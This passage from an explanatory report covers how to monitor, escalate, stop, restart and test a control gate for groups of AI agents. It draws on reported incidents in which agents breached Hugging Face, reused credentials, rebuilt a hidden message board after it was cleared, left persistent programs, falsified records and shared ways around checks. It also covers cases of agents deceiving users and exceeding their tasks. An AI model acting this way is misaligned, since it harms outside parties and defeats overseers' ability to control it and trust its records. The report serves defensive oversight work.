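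That leaves little room for uneven arrivals. If cases arrive at random and review times average three minutes but vary widely, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about six minutes before a review begins. A fifth reviewer cuts the wait to under one minute. The company needs about 17 employees on 40-hour weeks to keep four reviewers on duty around the clock, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

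The larger problem is that drift creates more cases to review. Four reviewers can handle 80 an hour. If the agents start to misbehave and the share sent to reviewers rises from 1% to 2%, 144 cases arrive an hour and the backlog grows by 64 an hour. After two hours, a new case waits more than an hour and a half. A staffing plan based on ordinary days therefore provides too few reviewers during drift, when the company most needs them.

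A growing queue of cases awaiting review should raise its own alarm and automatically slow the agents down. Reviewers can also decide similar cases together. If forty agents ask to use the same new supplier, one reviewer can check that supplier once for all of them.

The retrospective system on Anthropic's platform flags about 100,000 transcripts every week. Reading them all at three minutes each would take 125 full-time employees, and a long transcript would take far more than three minutes. An automatic reviewer therefore has to sort them first, and it passes on only about 50. People can manage that many, but they see only what the reviewer rates as important.

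### When people stop reading the alarms

Hospitals have long dealt with this problem, which they call alarm fatigue. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) reported more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from monitors in five intensive care units with 77 beds. Of the 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythms that they examined, 88.8% were false. Staff who hear that many false alarms have good reason to expect the next one to be false.

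Rare faults are also harder to notice, even for people looking for them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers at a gate face a similar imbalance between ordinary and dangerous cases, although judging an agent's order is a different task from searching an image.

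Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This could have the same cause, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests carefully, because most requests may have been harmless.

The company can estimate how many harmful orders its reviewers catch by planting cases with known answers. Its reviewers handle 1,728 cases a day, so it could add 20 harmful orders that software will cancel whatever the reviewer decides. If reviewers stop 14 of them, they probably catch around 70% of similar real cases. The company can also track review times. If four reviewers suddenly get through 300 cases an hour, they are spending an average of 48 seconds on each, and the company should check whether they still open the evidence.

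Reviewers also need to see the evidence itself, because a summary can leave out the danger. This happened with a summary produced when METR searched the Hugging Face transcripts. A reviewer who read only that summary, however carefully, might have approved a malicious change.

### A ladder of responses

Escalation lets the company act on weak evidence without stopping everything. The table gives example triggers and times for the fifty purchasing agents, but nobody has tested this combination. Quarantine means cutting an agent off from shared channels and tools while someone examines it.

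| Step | Trigger | Who or what decides | Time allowed | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | One weak signal about one agent | Software | None needed | The record stays and counts towards later alarms |
| Slow | An alarm on group spending, or a review queue longer than 20 cases | Software applies lower limits, and the purchasing manager may lift them | 2 hours | The limits stay, and software holds all new orders |
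| Hold one action | An order breaks a rule, or the gate lacks a fact it needs | The gate holds the order, and a reviewer decides | 30 minutes | The gate refuses the order |
| Quarantine one agent | Two independent signals, or one attempt to get around the gate | Software isolates the agent, and the on-call engineer decides on its release | 30 minutes | The agent stays isolated |
| Cut a shared channel | Three agents act on the same false claim, or agents use an unauthorised channel | The on-call engineer | 15 minutes | Software closes the channel |
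| Stop the group | Harmful activity continues on another channel, or the gate's monitor fails | Any on-call responder | 10 minutes | Software stops the group |
| Notify outsiders | Evidence that the agents have affected another organisation's systems, money or data | The head of security, with legal advice | 24 hours, or any shorter legal deadline | A named deputy takes over the duty |

A company need not take the escalation steps in order. The table lists notifying outsiders last because it concerns people outside the company, but if an agent breaks into a supplier's computer, the company should stop the group and call the supplier at once. The supplier may need to change its passwords while the company is still working out what happened.

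The time limits are safe only if something restrains the agents in the meantime. A group of 1,200 agents takes 3,600 consequential actions in 30 minutes, so while a step waits for a person, software should at least hold the type of action that caused the alarm.

The last column matters most at night, and each step needs its own choice. The US government's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SI-17 Fail-Safe Procedures*, lets the organisation choose how to respond to a failure, and the options include alerting an operator, shutting processes down, restarting the system and doing nothing. The term "fail-safe" in a contract therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents will stop.

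Members of a group may also react to the thresholds themselves, as investors do. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. At 20%, they close for the day. In January 2016, China introduced its own circuit breaker, which halted trading for 15 minutes at 5% and closed the market at 7%. On 4 and 7 January, prices hit the first limit, then hit the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the system from 8 January and blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before a halt traps them. Prices were already falling for other reasons, so the two days don't show how much the limits added, but they do show that a pause can fail to calm investors who know a closure comes next. Agents might likewise hurry orders through before a stop, or split them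 to stay under a limit. OpenAI's agents spent days planning around a scoring check that they had only inferred. The company should therefore keep exact alarm levels out of the agents' reach and set the steps far enough apart for staff to act between them.

### OpenAI's rules and the federal guidance

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted rules that cover part of this ladder. Its monitors notify security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, go at any hour to on-call staff, who may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

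These rules require someone to make a case for continuing, whereas before someone had to make a case for stopping, and on 27 June nobody did so successfully. The two half-hours can still add up to an hour, and the 30 minutes for notification is only a goal. In the early stages, the agents' main message board received about 400 messages an hour.

In August, OpenAI was still building software to terminate evaluations automatically when staff don't respond to a page "within a short period of time", which it doesn't define. Until that software works, the expected pause depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI was also still writing its list of triggers by severity. The list is to include unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, which staff noticed in June but didn't stop.

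On 16 October, the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published broader guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI. The guidance asks developers to write down how they would respond to defined scenarios and to build the means to enforce those responses automatically, in effect an escalation ladder. It also asks for severity scores, but lists these under future work, so companies don't yet share a scale.

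The guidance goes further in two ways than the rules OpenAI has described. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it calls for automatically shutting down the affected agents' runs and pausing similar agents. Pausing similar agents makes sense where copies of one model are likely to share a flaw. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should have shutdown policies for cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Under such a policy, a monitor that stops reporting would be treated as an alarm.

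Practitioners also support automatic responses. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that more than 400 people joined a NIST workshop on AI incidents, where participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. The warning is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents first took internal data less than a day after one of them posted working credentials.

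### Who can stop work that the organisation wants finished

An alarm is hardest to act on when it concerns valuable work. The purchasing manager who wants full shelves, or a research team that wants its test results, can usually find an innocent explanation, and most of the time it will be correct.

A simple calculation shows why they may still decide wrongly. Suppose pausing the agents costs $2,000 and leaving a real fault running costs $200,000. If a pause prevents all of that harm, it pays whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2,000/200,000, or 1%. An alarm that is correct only 4% of the time therefore justifies a pause, even though 24 out of 25 pauses will turn out to be unnecessary.

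Now suppose that $180,000 of the harm would fall on other companies. The purchasing company itself would lose $20,000, so a pause is worth the cost to it only if the probability of harm is above 10%, and it would ignore the same alarm. A manager whose bonus depends on deliveries may set an even higher threshold.

The company can reduce this bias by letting any on-call responder stop the group without the project owner's consent. The owner can appeal to someone who doesn't depend on the project, but the agents stay stopped during the appeal. Responders also need to know that an unnecessary stop won't count against them, or they will have a strong reason not to use this authority.

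OpenAI intends to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board-level committee oversees safety practices. The federal guidance also gives the decision to start or resume to senior leaders, who must find the risk acceptable. Senior leaders can weigh risks to the whole company, but they are also the most committed to its schedule. The guidance recommends independent outside auditors, which partly addresses this problem.

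Companies do sometimes stop work they want finished. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, while it strengthened its research systems and monitoring. But its leaders did so after the attack had become public, so the pause is little evidence of whether one engineer at three in the morning would stop an important run because of an ambiguous alert.

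### What the law requires

If companies bear only part of the harm, there is a case for an outside authority that can order a stop. Federal proposals to create one had not become law by late November 2026, according to Tam, in *United States*. Some state reporting duties were already in force or about to start. The table combines accounts from several news and legal sources, introduced in the text below.

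| Measure | What it requires or would require | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and imminent danger to life within 24 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with annual audits from 2028 |
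| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Keep the ability to stop a system, obey federal stop orders, report incidents within 15 days | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | As introduced, would bar new state duties on incident reporting | Introduced, not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Report major incidents, with a court able to halt a model | Private draft shared with members of Congress |
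| Federal key practices | Prepare to stop agents, and notify affected parties and the government | Voluntary |

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, comes closest to a legal duty to build a stop mechanism. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

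According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would let the Homeland Security secretary issue an order that the company would have to carry out, but the government would have no switch of its own. Companies would have to be able to refuse new requests, restrict users, reduce computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials could start with a mild measure, much as in the ladder above. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also lists moving dependent services to a backup system and mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

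The bill probably wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It covers systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, and most of them ran on a model that the company never intended to release. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that Lieu and Moran nonetheless cited the attack as an example of the danger.

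Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) mentions concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident, but this is doubtful because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes a stronger objection in the same article. He thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with an intrusion, and he warns that companies might do only what the minimum standard requires. His point about speed is persuasive for an attack that unfolds over hours, but it applies less to the duty to maintain a working stop, which the company's own staff could use without waiting for an order.

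Anthropic's draft would set a much higher bar for government action. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and near-term, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Requiring a court order would guard against misuse of this power, but would probably be too slow for an emergency stop.

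The state laws focus on reporting. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that a company in New York has 72 hours to report an incident to the state, starting when it determines that the incident has happened or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. The 24-hour warning goes to an authority such as the police and doesn't replace the report to the state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

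Deadlines help only if the event legally counts as an incident. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. The voluntary federal guidance has a wider definition, which covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, even if they affect no one outside. It also calls for companies to share near-misses. The message board that staff found on 27 June would probably have qualified under this guidance.

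The White House's new AI task force has also said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In mid-October the task force put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

These deadlines don't make a company notice the problem sooner. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Even if a 72-hour rule had covered the event, the 72 hours would have started only in late September, after most of the delay had passed. Hoefer also points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when, which gives companies a reason to write less down.

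The purchasing company is far too small for the state laws and the two stop proposals to apply to it, so its ability to stop its agents would depend on what it builds and what its contracts provide. Tam advises businesses that use these models to restrict the systems' permissions, set up ways to suspend autonomous functions and check their contracts with developers for reporting duties. Those duties matter because the developer may be the first to discover a fault in the underlying model, and the company can't respond by pausing its agents unless someone tells it about the fault.

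## Stopping a group, restarting it and testing the gate

To stop its fifty agents, the purchasing company has to do more than end fifty programs. A supplier may be waiting for the second half of a payment, helper programs that the agents started may still be running, and the notes that caused the trouble are still in the common file. The company has to plan for all of this before the first alarm, then test the plan.

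### Why a group is harder to stop than one agent

Agents in a group often share tasks. Suppose one agent has ordered 200 shelves, another is about to order the brackets, and a third has paid half the deposit. If all three stop at once, the company gets shelves it can't put up, or loses the deposit. The gate could instead refuse new work but allow a short list of finishing steps, such as paying the rest of the deposit or cancelling the order. The company should write that list in advance, because a misbehaving agent could describe almost anything as finishing its work.

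Agents can also start other agents. If each of the fifty has started two helpers, stopping only the fifty leaves 100 agents running, which may start more. The gate therefore has to block new starts first, then stop every agent, then count again. Even a careful search can miss something. By 23 July, OpenAI's responders had reported shutting down every workload that used the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack. They later found another saved version of a model from that family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

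A password or access key still works after the agent that obtained it has stopped, so responders have to cancel it with whoever issued it. They also have to look for accounts that agents created. OpenAI removed 22 such administrator accounts on 20 July. Cancelling accounts is not enough if agents have copied the means of creating new ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found such material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access, which they could do whether or not the agents that had left it were still running.

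Agents can also leave behind programs that a count of running agents would miss. According to METR, some of OpenAI's agents set up automatic triggers that sent information about the scorer to the message board after the agents had finished. Others left a program on Hugging Face's servers that regularly fetched new instructions.

Messages also outlast the agents that wrote them, and a restarted agent may take an old message as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it considered an action against Hugging Face unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If a message like that is still there after a stop, it could have the same effect on the next agent that reads it.

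### How the message board came back

OpenAI cleared the agents' message board as a side effect of rebuilding its failed software repository, which came back online early on 6 July. It had also preserved the old storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the route agents had used to become administrators. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

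Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and began a new board that afternoon, less than three days after the rebuilt repository came online. They had stored their earlier messages inside files, but this time they used another ordinary feature of the repository, which required only the permissions they needed to install software.

Clearing the board removed the messages but not the conditions that led agents to write them. The agents still shared a service where one could leave a mark that another could read, and many still had impossible tasks. During training, the model had also picked up a habit of leaving notes, which deleting files could not undo.

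Before restarting, OpenAI could have tested for the channel directly. In a sealed copy of the system, a tester would give one agent a random word and ask it to pass the word to an agent in a separate run by any means it can find. If the second agent reports the word, the two runs are not isolated. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that they are isolated, because a more capable agent or one with more time might succeed. The test should therefore use the strongest model available and give it plenty of time.

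### Full stop, quarantine or a cut channel

The company can stop the whole group, quarantine the agents it suspects, or cut a shared channel while work continues. Each choice leaves something running and can itself cause harm.

| Option | What it stops | What may continue | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | All work by the agents | Programs and credentials that agents left elsewhere | Half-finished payments, late orders, and lost evidence if staff delete the agents' machines |
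| Quarantine of a subgroup | Actions and messages by the suspects | Drift among agents nobody suspects | Other agents wait for the missing work or guess its result |
| Cut channel | Further spread through that channel | Harmful actions by agents that have already read the messages | Agents work from old information or look for another channel |

Quarantine does the least damage if the company knows which agents to isolate. Suppose 12 of the 50 agents believe a false claim, and a test identifies each of them with 80% probability. If the test's errors are independent, the chance of finding all 12 is 0.8¹², or about 7%. On average the test misses two or three agents, and these can keep repeating the claim. If each affected agent convinces 0.5 others on average, the missed agents will spread the claim to about as many more before it dies out. If each convinces more than one, the claim can spread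 through much of the group a second time.

Cutting the common file would stop that spread while the company looks for the affected agents. But if the agents also use the file to track the remaining budget, cutting it could cause the overspending that the gate should prevent, so the gate needs to keep its counters elsewhere. Cutting a channel also doesn't erase what agents have already learned. If the message board had been cut off, OpenAI's agents could still have used any Hugging Face credentials they had already copied from it.

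A full stop is the safer choice when the company can't tell which agents or channels are involved. The fifty agents place about 500 orders a day, so a two-day stop would delay about 1,000 orders. The company could probably accept that delay, but a hospital whose agents schedule operations might not be able to.

Stopping only part of a group can reduce the harm without ending it. After many of OpenAI's agents ended at once on 12 July, activity against Hugging Face fell significantly but did not stop. METR thinks a lack of useful results also contributed to the fall.

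If the company is unsure, it can first hold every outgoing action at the gate. If the alarm is false, it can release the held orders in minutes, but it may not be able to recover a payment that has already been sent.

### When a whole swarm takes its safe state at once

A robot's safe state is a condition in which it can wait without causing harm after something has gone wrong. A ground robot usually halts and a drone usually lands, though either may return to base first. Designers often choose this state with one robot in mind, but it can become dangerous when the whole group enters it at once.

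On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped simultaneously in Wuhan. Some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. The police reported no injuries. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, and minor collisions occurred. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) adds that the cars did not pull over, and that some stood in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Stopping in place was not a safe state on those roads, though it may be acceptable for one car on a quiet street.

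Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, they passed more than 7,000 dark lights in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. The slow answers added to the congestion. Each request was a sensible precaution, and a test with one car would not have revealed the backlog.

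Waymo's next step was better suited to a group. Smart Cities Dive quotes the company as saying it told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Because the cars could wait where they had parked, they did not all have to travel back at once.

A drone's battery limits how long it can wait. Suppose sixty drones return to a base where one can land every 20 seconds. The last has to wait nearly 20 minutes, so if each has power for only ten more minutes, about half will come down somewhere else. Halting in the air only postpones the problem, because hovering also uses power. If all sixty land where they are, there is no queue, but some may come down on a road or in a lake. The operator could call back the drones with the least power first and give the others landing sites along the way.

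If each robot halts when it loses radio contact, one failed transmitter can halt the whole swarm. An operator can let robots with enough power and a clear path finish a short move before halting, so that they don't stop in a doorway or on a crossing.

### Restarting in steps

The company should restart its agents in a fixed order, because some steps destroy what others need:

1. Copy the logs, messages, files and agents' memories to a place where agents can't write, before anyone deletes anything.
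2. Find out which agents took part, how they influenced one another and why the gate allowed it.
3. Cancel credentials, remove programs that agents left behind, and restore shared files and memories from a copy that predates the trouble.
4. Restart a few agents with strict limits and keep the suspect channel closed.
5. Add more agents in steps, and go back a step if the group's behaviour moves away from its baseline.

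OpenAI's responders had preserved files from an outside account, and credentials in those files linked the two cases, which helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the attackers. If the responders had deleted the files, they might have taken longer to find the connection.

Choosing a clean copy for the third step is hard because the trouble can start well before the first automatic alert. At OpenAI, a copy from the day before the first alert would have contained more than six weeks of agents' messages. The company has to use the preserved records to work out when the trouble started and choose a copy from before then.

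A trial with a few agents can also miss failures that appear only in a larger group. Suppose each agent that reads a false note has a 9% chance of believing it. In a trial group of five, each note has four other readers, so a mistaken agent convinces 0.36 others on average and the error soon dies out. If all fifty agents return and twenty read each note, the average rises to 1.8 and the error can spread widely. The company should therefore watch the group again after every increase in size.

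OpenAI's agents used their board mostly to discuss unsolved tasks, so a trial with easy tasks might have produced little discussion for that reason alone. The company's trial should therefore include the conditions under which the group failed, and it should run in a sealed copy where the agents can't place real orders.

On 8 July, a day after cyber evaluations resumed, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. After the attack, it began approving workloads one at a time, and even lower-risk cyber evaluations did not restart automatically. On 26 August, some research was slowly resuming, while other work still needed stronger protections.

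### What an investigation should find out

In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should first establish which models were involved, what the conditions were, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed. They should also ask whether agents deceived people, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

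The investigators would then look for the cause and ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably remove its causes. The last question matters most for a restart. On 6 July, OpenAI had fixed a real flaw in its repository, but the fix did not deal with the impossible tasks or the habit of leaving notes.

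To answer such questions, investigators would need complete transcripts and interviews with staff. They might also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could provide basic facts sooner. The purchasing company can't inspect its provider's training data, but it can run the same tasks with and without the common file to see whether the file is the cause. It could restart before it has every answer, as long as it keeps the parts it can't yet explain closed.

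METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows why investigators shouldn't rely on agents' own accounts. It documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each one for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five of the 44 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

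None of the agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion is less reassuring because OpenAI's agents falsified records in July. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. An investigator should therefore check that the records are intact before drawing conclusions from them.

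The 44 cases don't show how often agents misbehave or which company's agents are worst. Anthropic's published safety reports supplied 21 cases and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, but that difference may only reflect how much each company disclosed. METR chose another 18 from its own tests because they were interesting, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. The two scores also don't measure coordination, so anyone investigating a group has to work out separately which agents influenced which.

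### Testing the gate before relying on it

To test the gate, the company can plant faults that the gate should catch, such as an order to an uncleared supplier, a summary that turns a safety rule into a preference, or ten orders that together exceed the budget. It should mix these with ordinary orders, because a gate that blocked everything would also catch every fault.

If the gate stops all 100 planted faults, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the gate's miss rate is below about 3%. A gate that misses 3% of faults would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of stopping all 100, if the trials are independent. In general, no misses in *n* trials gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. To show that the miss rate is below about 1%, the company needs 300 trials without a miss, and for 0.1% it needs 3,000. A single miss in 100 trials raises the limit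 to about 4.7%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 100 faults are ten versions each of ten basic faults, and all versions of a fault pass or fail together, the company has in effect run only ten trials, and the upper limit rises to about 26%.

Even a large number of independent trials overstates how well the gate will handle agents that work together, because these agents can share what they learn. If the gate misses 3% of the methods for getting round it, an agent that tries one method has a 3% chance of succeeding. If fifty agents each try a different method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. That agent can tell the others, and all fifty can then use the method until someone closes the gap. On OpenAI's message board, agents reproduced techniques that others had found.

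Coordinated faults can also arrive together and overload the reviewers, as Waymo's requests for confirmation did. A gate that compares agents with each other may catch every faulty agent when a test plants them one at a time, but miss a fault that most agents share. The company therefore needs tests in which planted agents can exchange messages, split a forbidden action between them and act at the same time.

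To test whether the gate detects drift, the company could replay a normal month with orders growing by 1% a day in five agents, then in thirty, then in all fifty. The group's total spending hardly changes at first when only five agents drift, so the gate has to detect the change in individual agents. If all fifty drift, it has to rely on a fixed baseline or an outside record.

The company can easily simulate a silent reviewer by asking a reviewer to ignore a case. It then checks whether the gate applies the default on its escalation ladder when the time runs out. The company should repeat the test at night with the on-call engineer's phone switched off, and again with the gate's own monitor disabled.

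Finally, the company should time a full stop, from the alarm to the last agent action that appears in either the suppliers' records or the gate's log. Before the drill, the tester can start a helper agent that isn't on the list of members and give it an access key that the stop should disable. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly five a minute. At that average pace, agents would take about 50 more actions during a stop that lasts ten minutes, and about 1,600 during one that lasts five and a half hours, which is how long OpenAI took to begin stopping runs after its alert on 19 July.

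The first drill can use a copy of the group, but only a drill on the live group shows whether staff can reach the controls and whether real suppliers stop receiving orders.

People who build a gate tend to test for the failures they had in mind when they designed it. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week outside tests of the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The results appeared in March and October 2026, and both tests found new weaknesses. Companies with far fewer resources should expect outsiders to find weaknesses in their systems too.

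### Acceptance criteria for an assessor

An assessor could use the criteria below to decide whether a gate is ready. They combine the evidence and calculations so far, but they are not an existing standard and nobody has validated them as a set. The numbers are starting points for the fifty purchasing agents, and more dangerous work would need stricter ones. The assessor should repeat the tests whenever the model, tools or permissions change.

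| What to check | Test | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Attempt critical actions by every known route, and compare outside records with the gate's log | Every action appears in the log |
| Planted faults | At least 300 independent faults, mixed with ordinary work | No misses, which limits the miss rate to about 1% at 95% confidence |
| False alarms | Replay a normal month | Reviewers can handle every case within its time limit, even at twice the usual number |
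| Group limits | Many agents make requests at once when a budget is nearly spent | The total never exceeds the limit |
| Simultaneous drift | Shift 10%, 60% and 100% of the agents | An alarm within the agreed detection delay each time |
| Coordinated faults | Planted agents share successful methods and split forbidden actions | The gate detects the shared method and stops its further use within the agreed time |
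| Hidden channels | Isolated agents try to pass a random word | No word gets through in repeated trials with the strongest available model |
| Silent reviewer | Nobody answers, by day and at night, and the monitor fails | The gate applies the correct default on time in every trial |
| Timed stop | Stop the group while an unlisted helper is running | All agents stop within ten minutes, and outside records show no later actions |
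| Robot safe states | The whole swarm halts, lands or returns at once, first in simulation and then in a closed area | No collisions, blocked exits or robots that run out of power on the way |
| Restart | Restore from a clean copy and bring agents back in steps | Old credentials fail, old messages are gone, and someone outside the project approves each step |
| Outside test | Independent testers try to defeat the gate | The company fixes every serious weakness, and the testers confirm the repairs |
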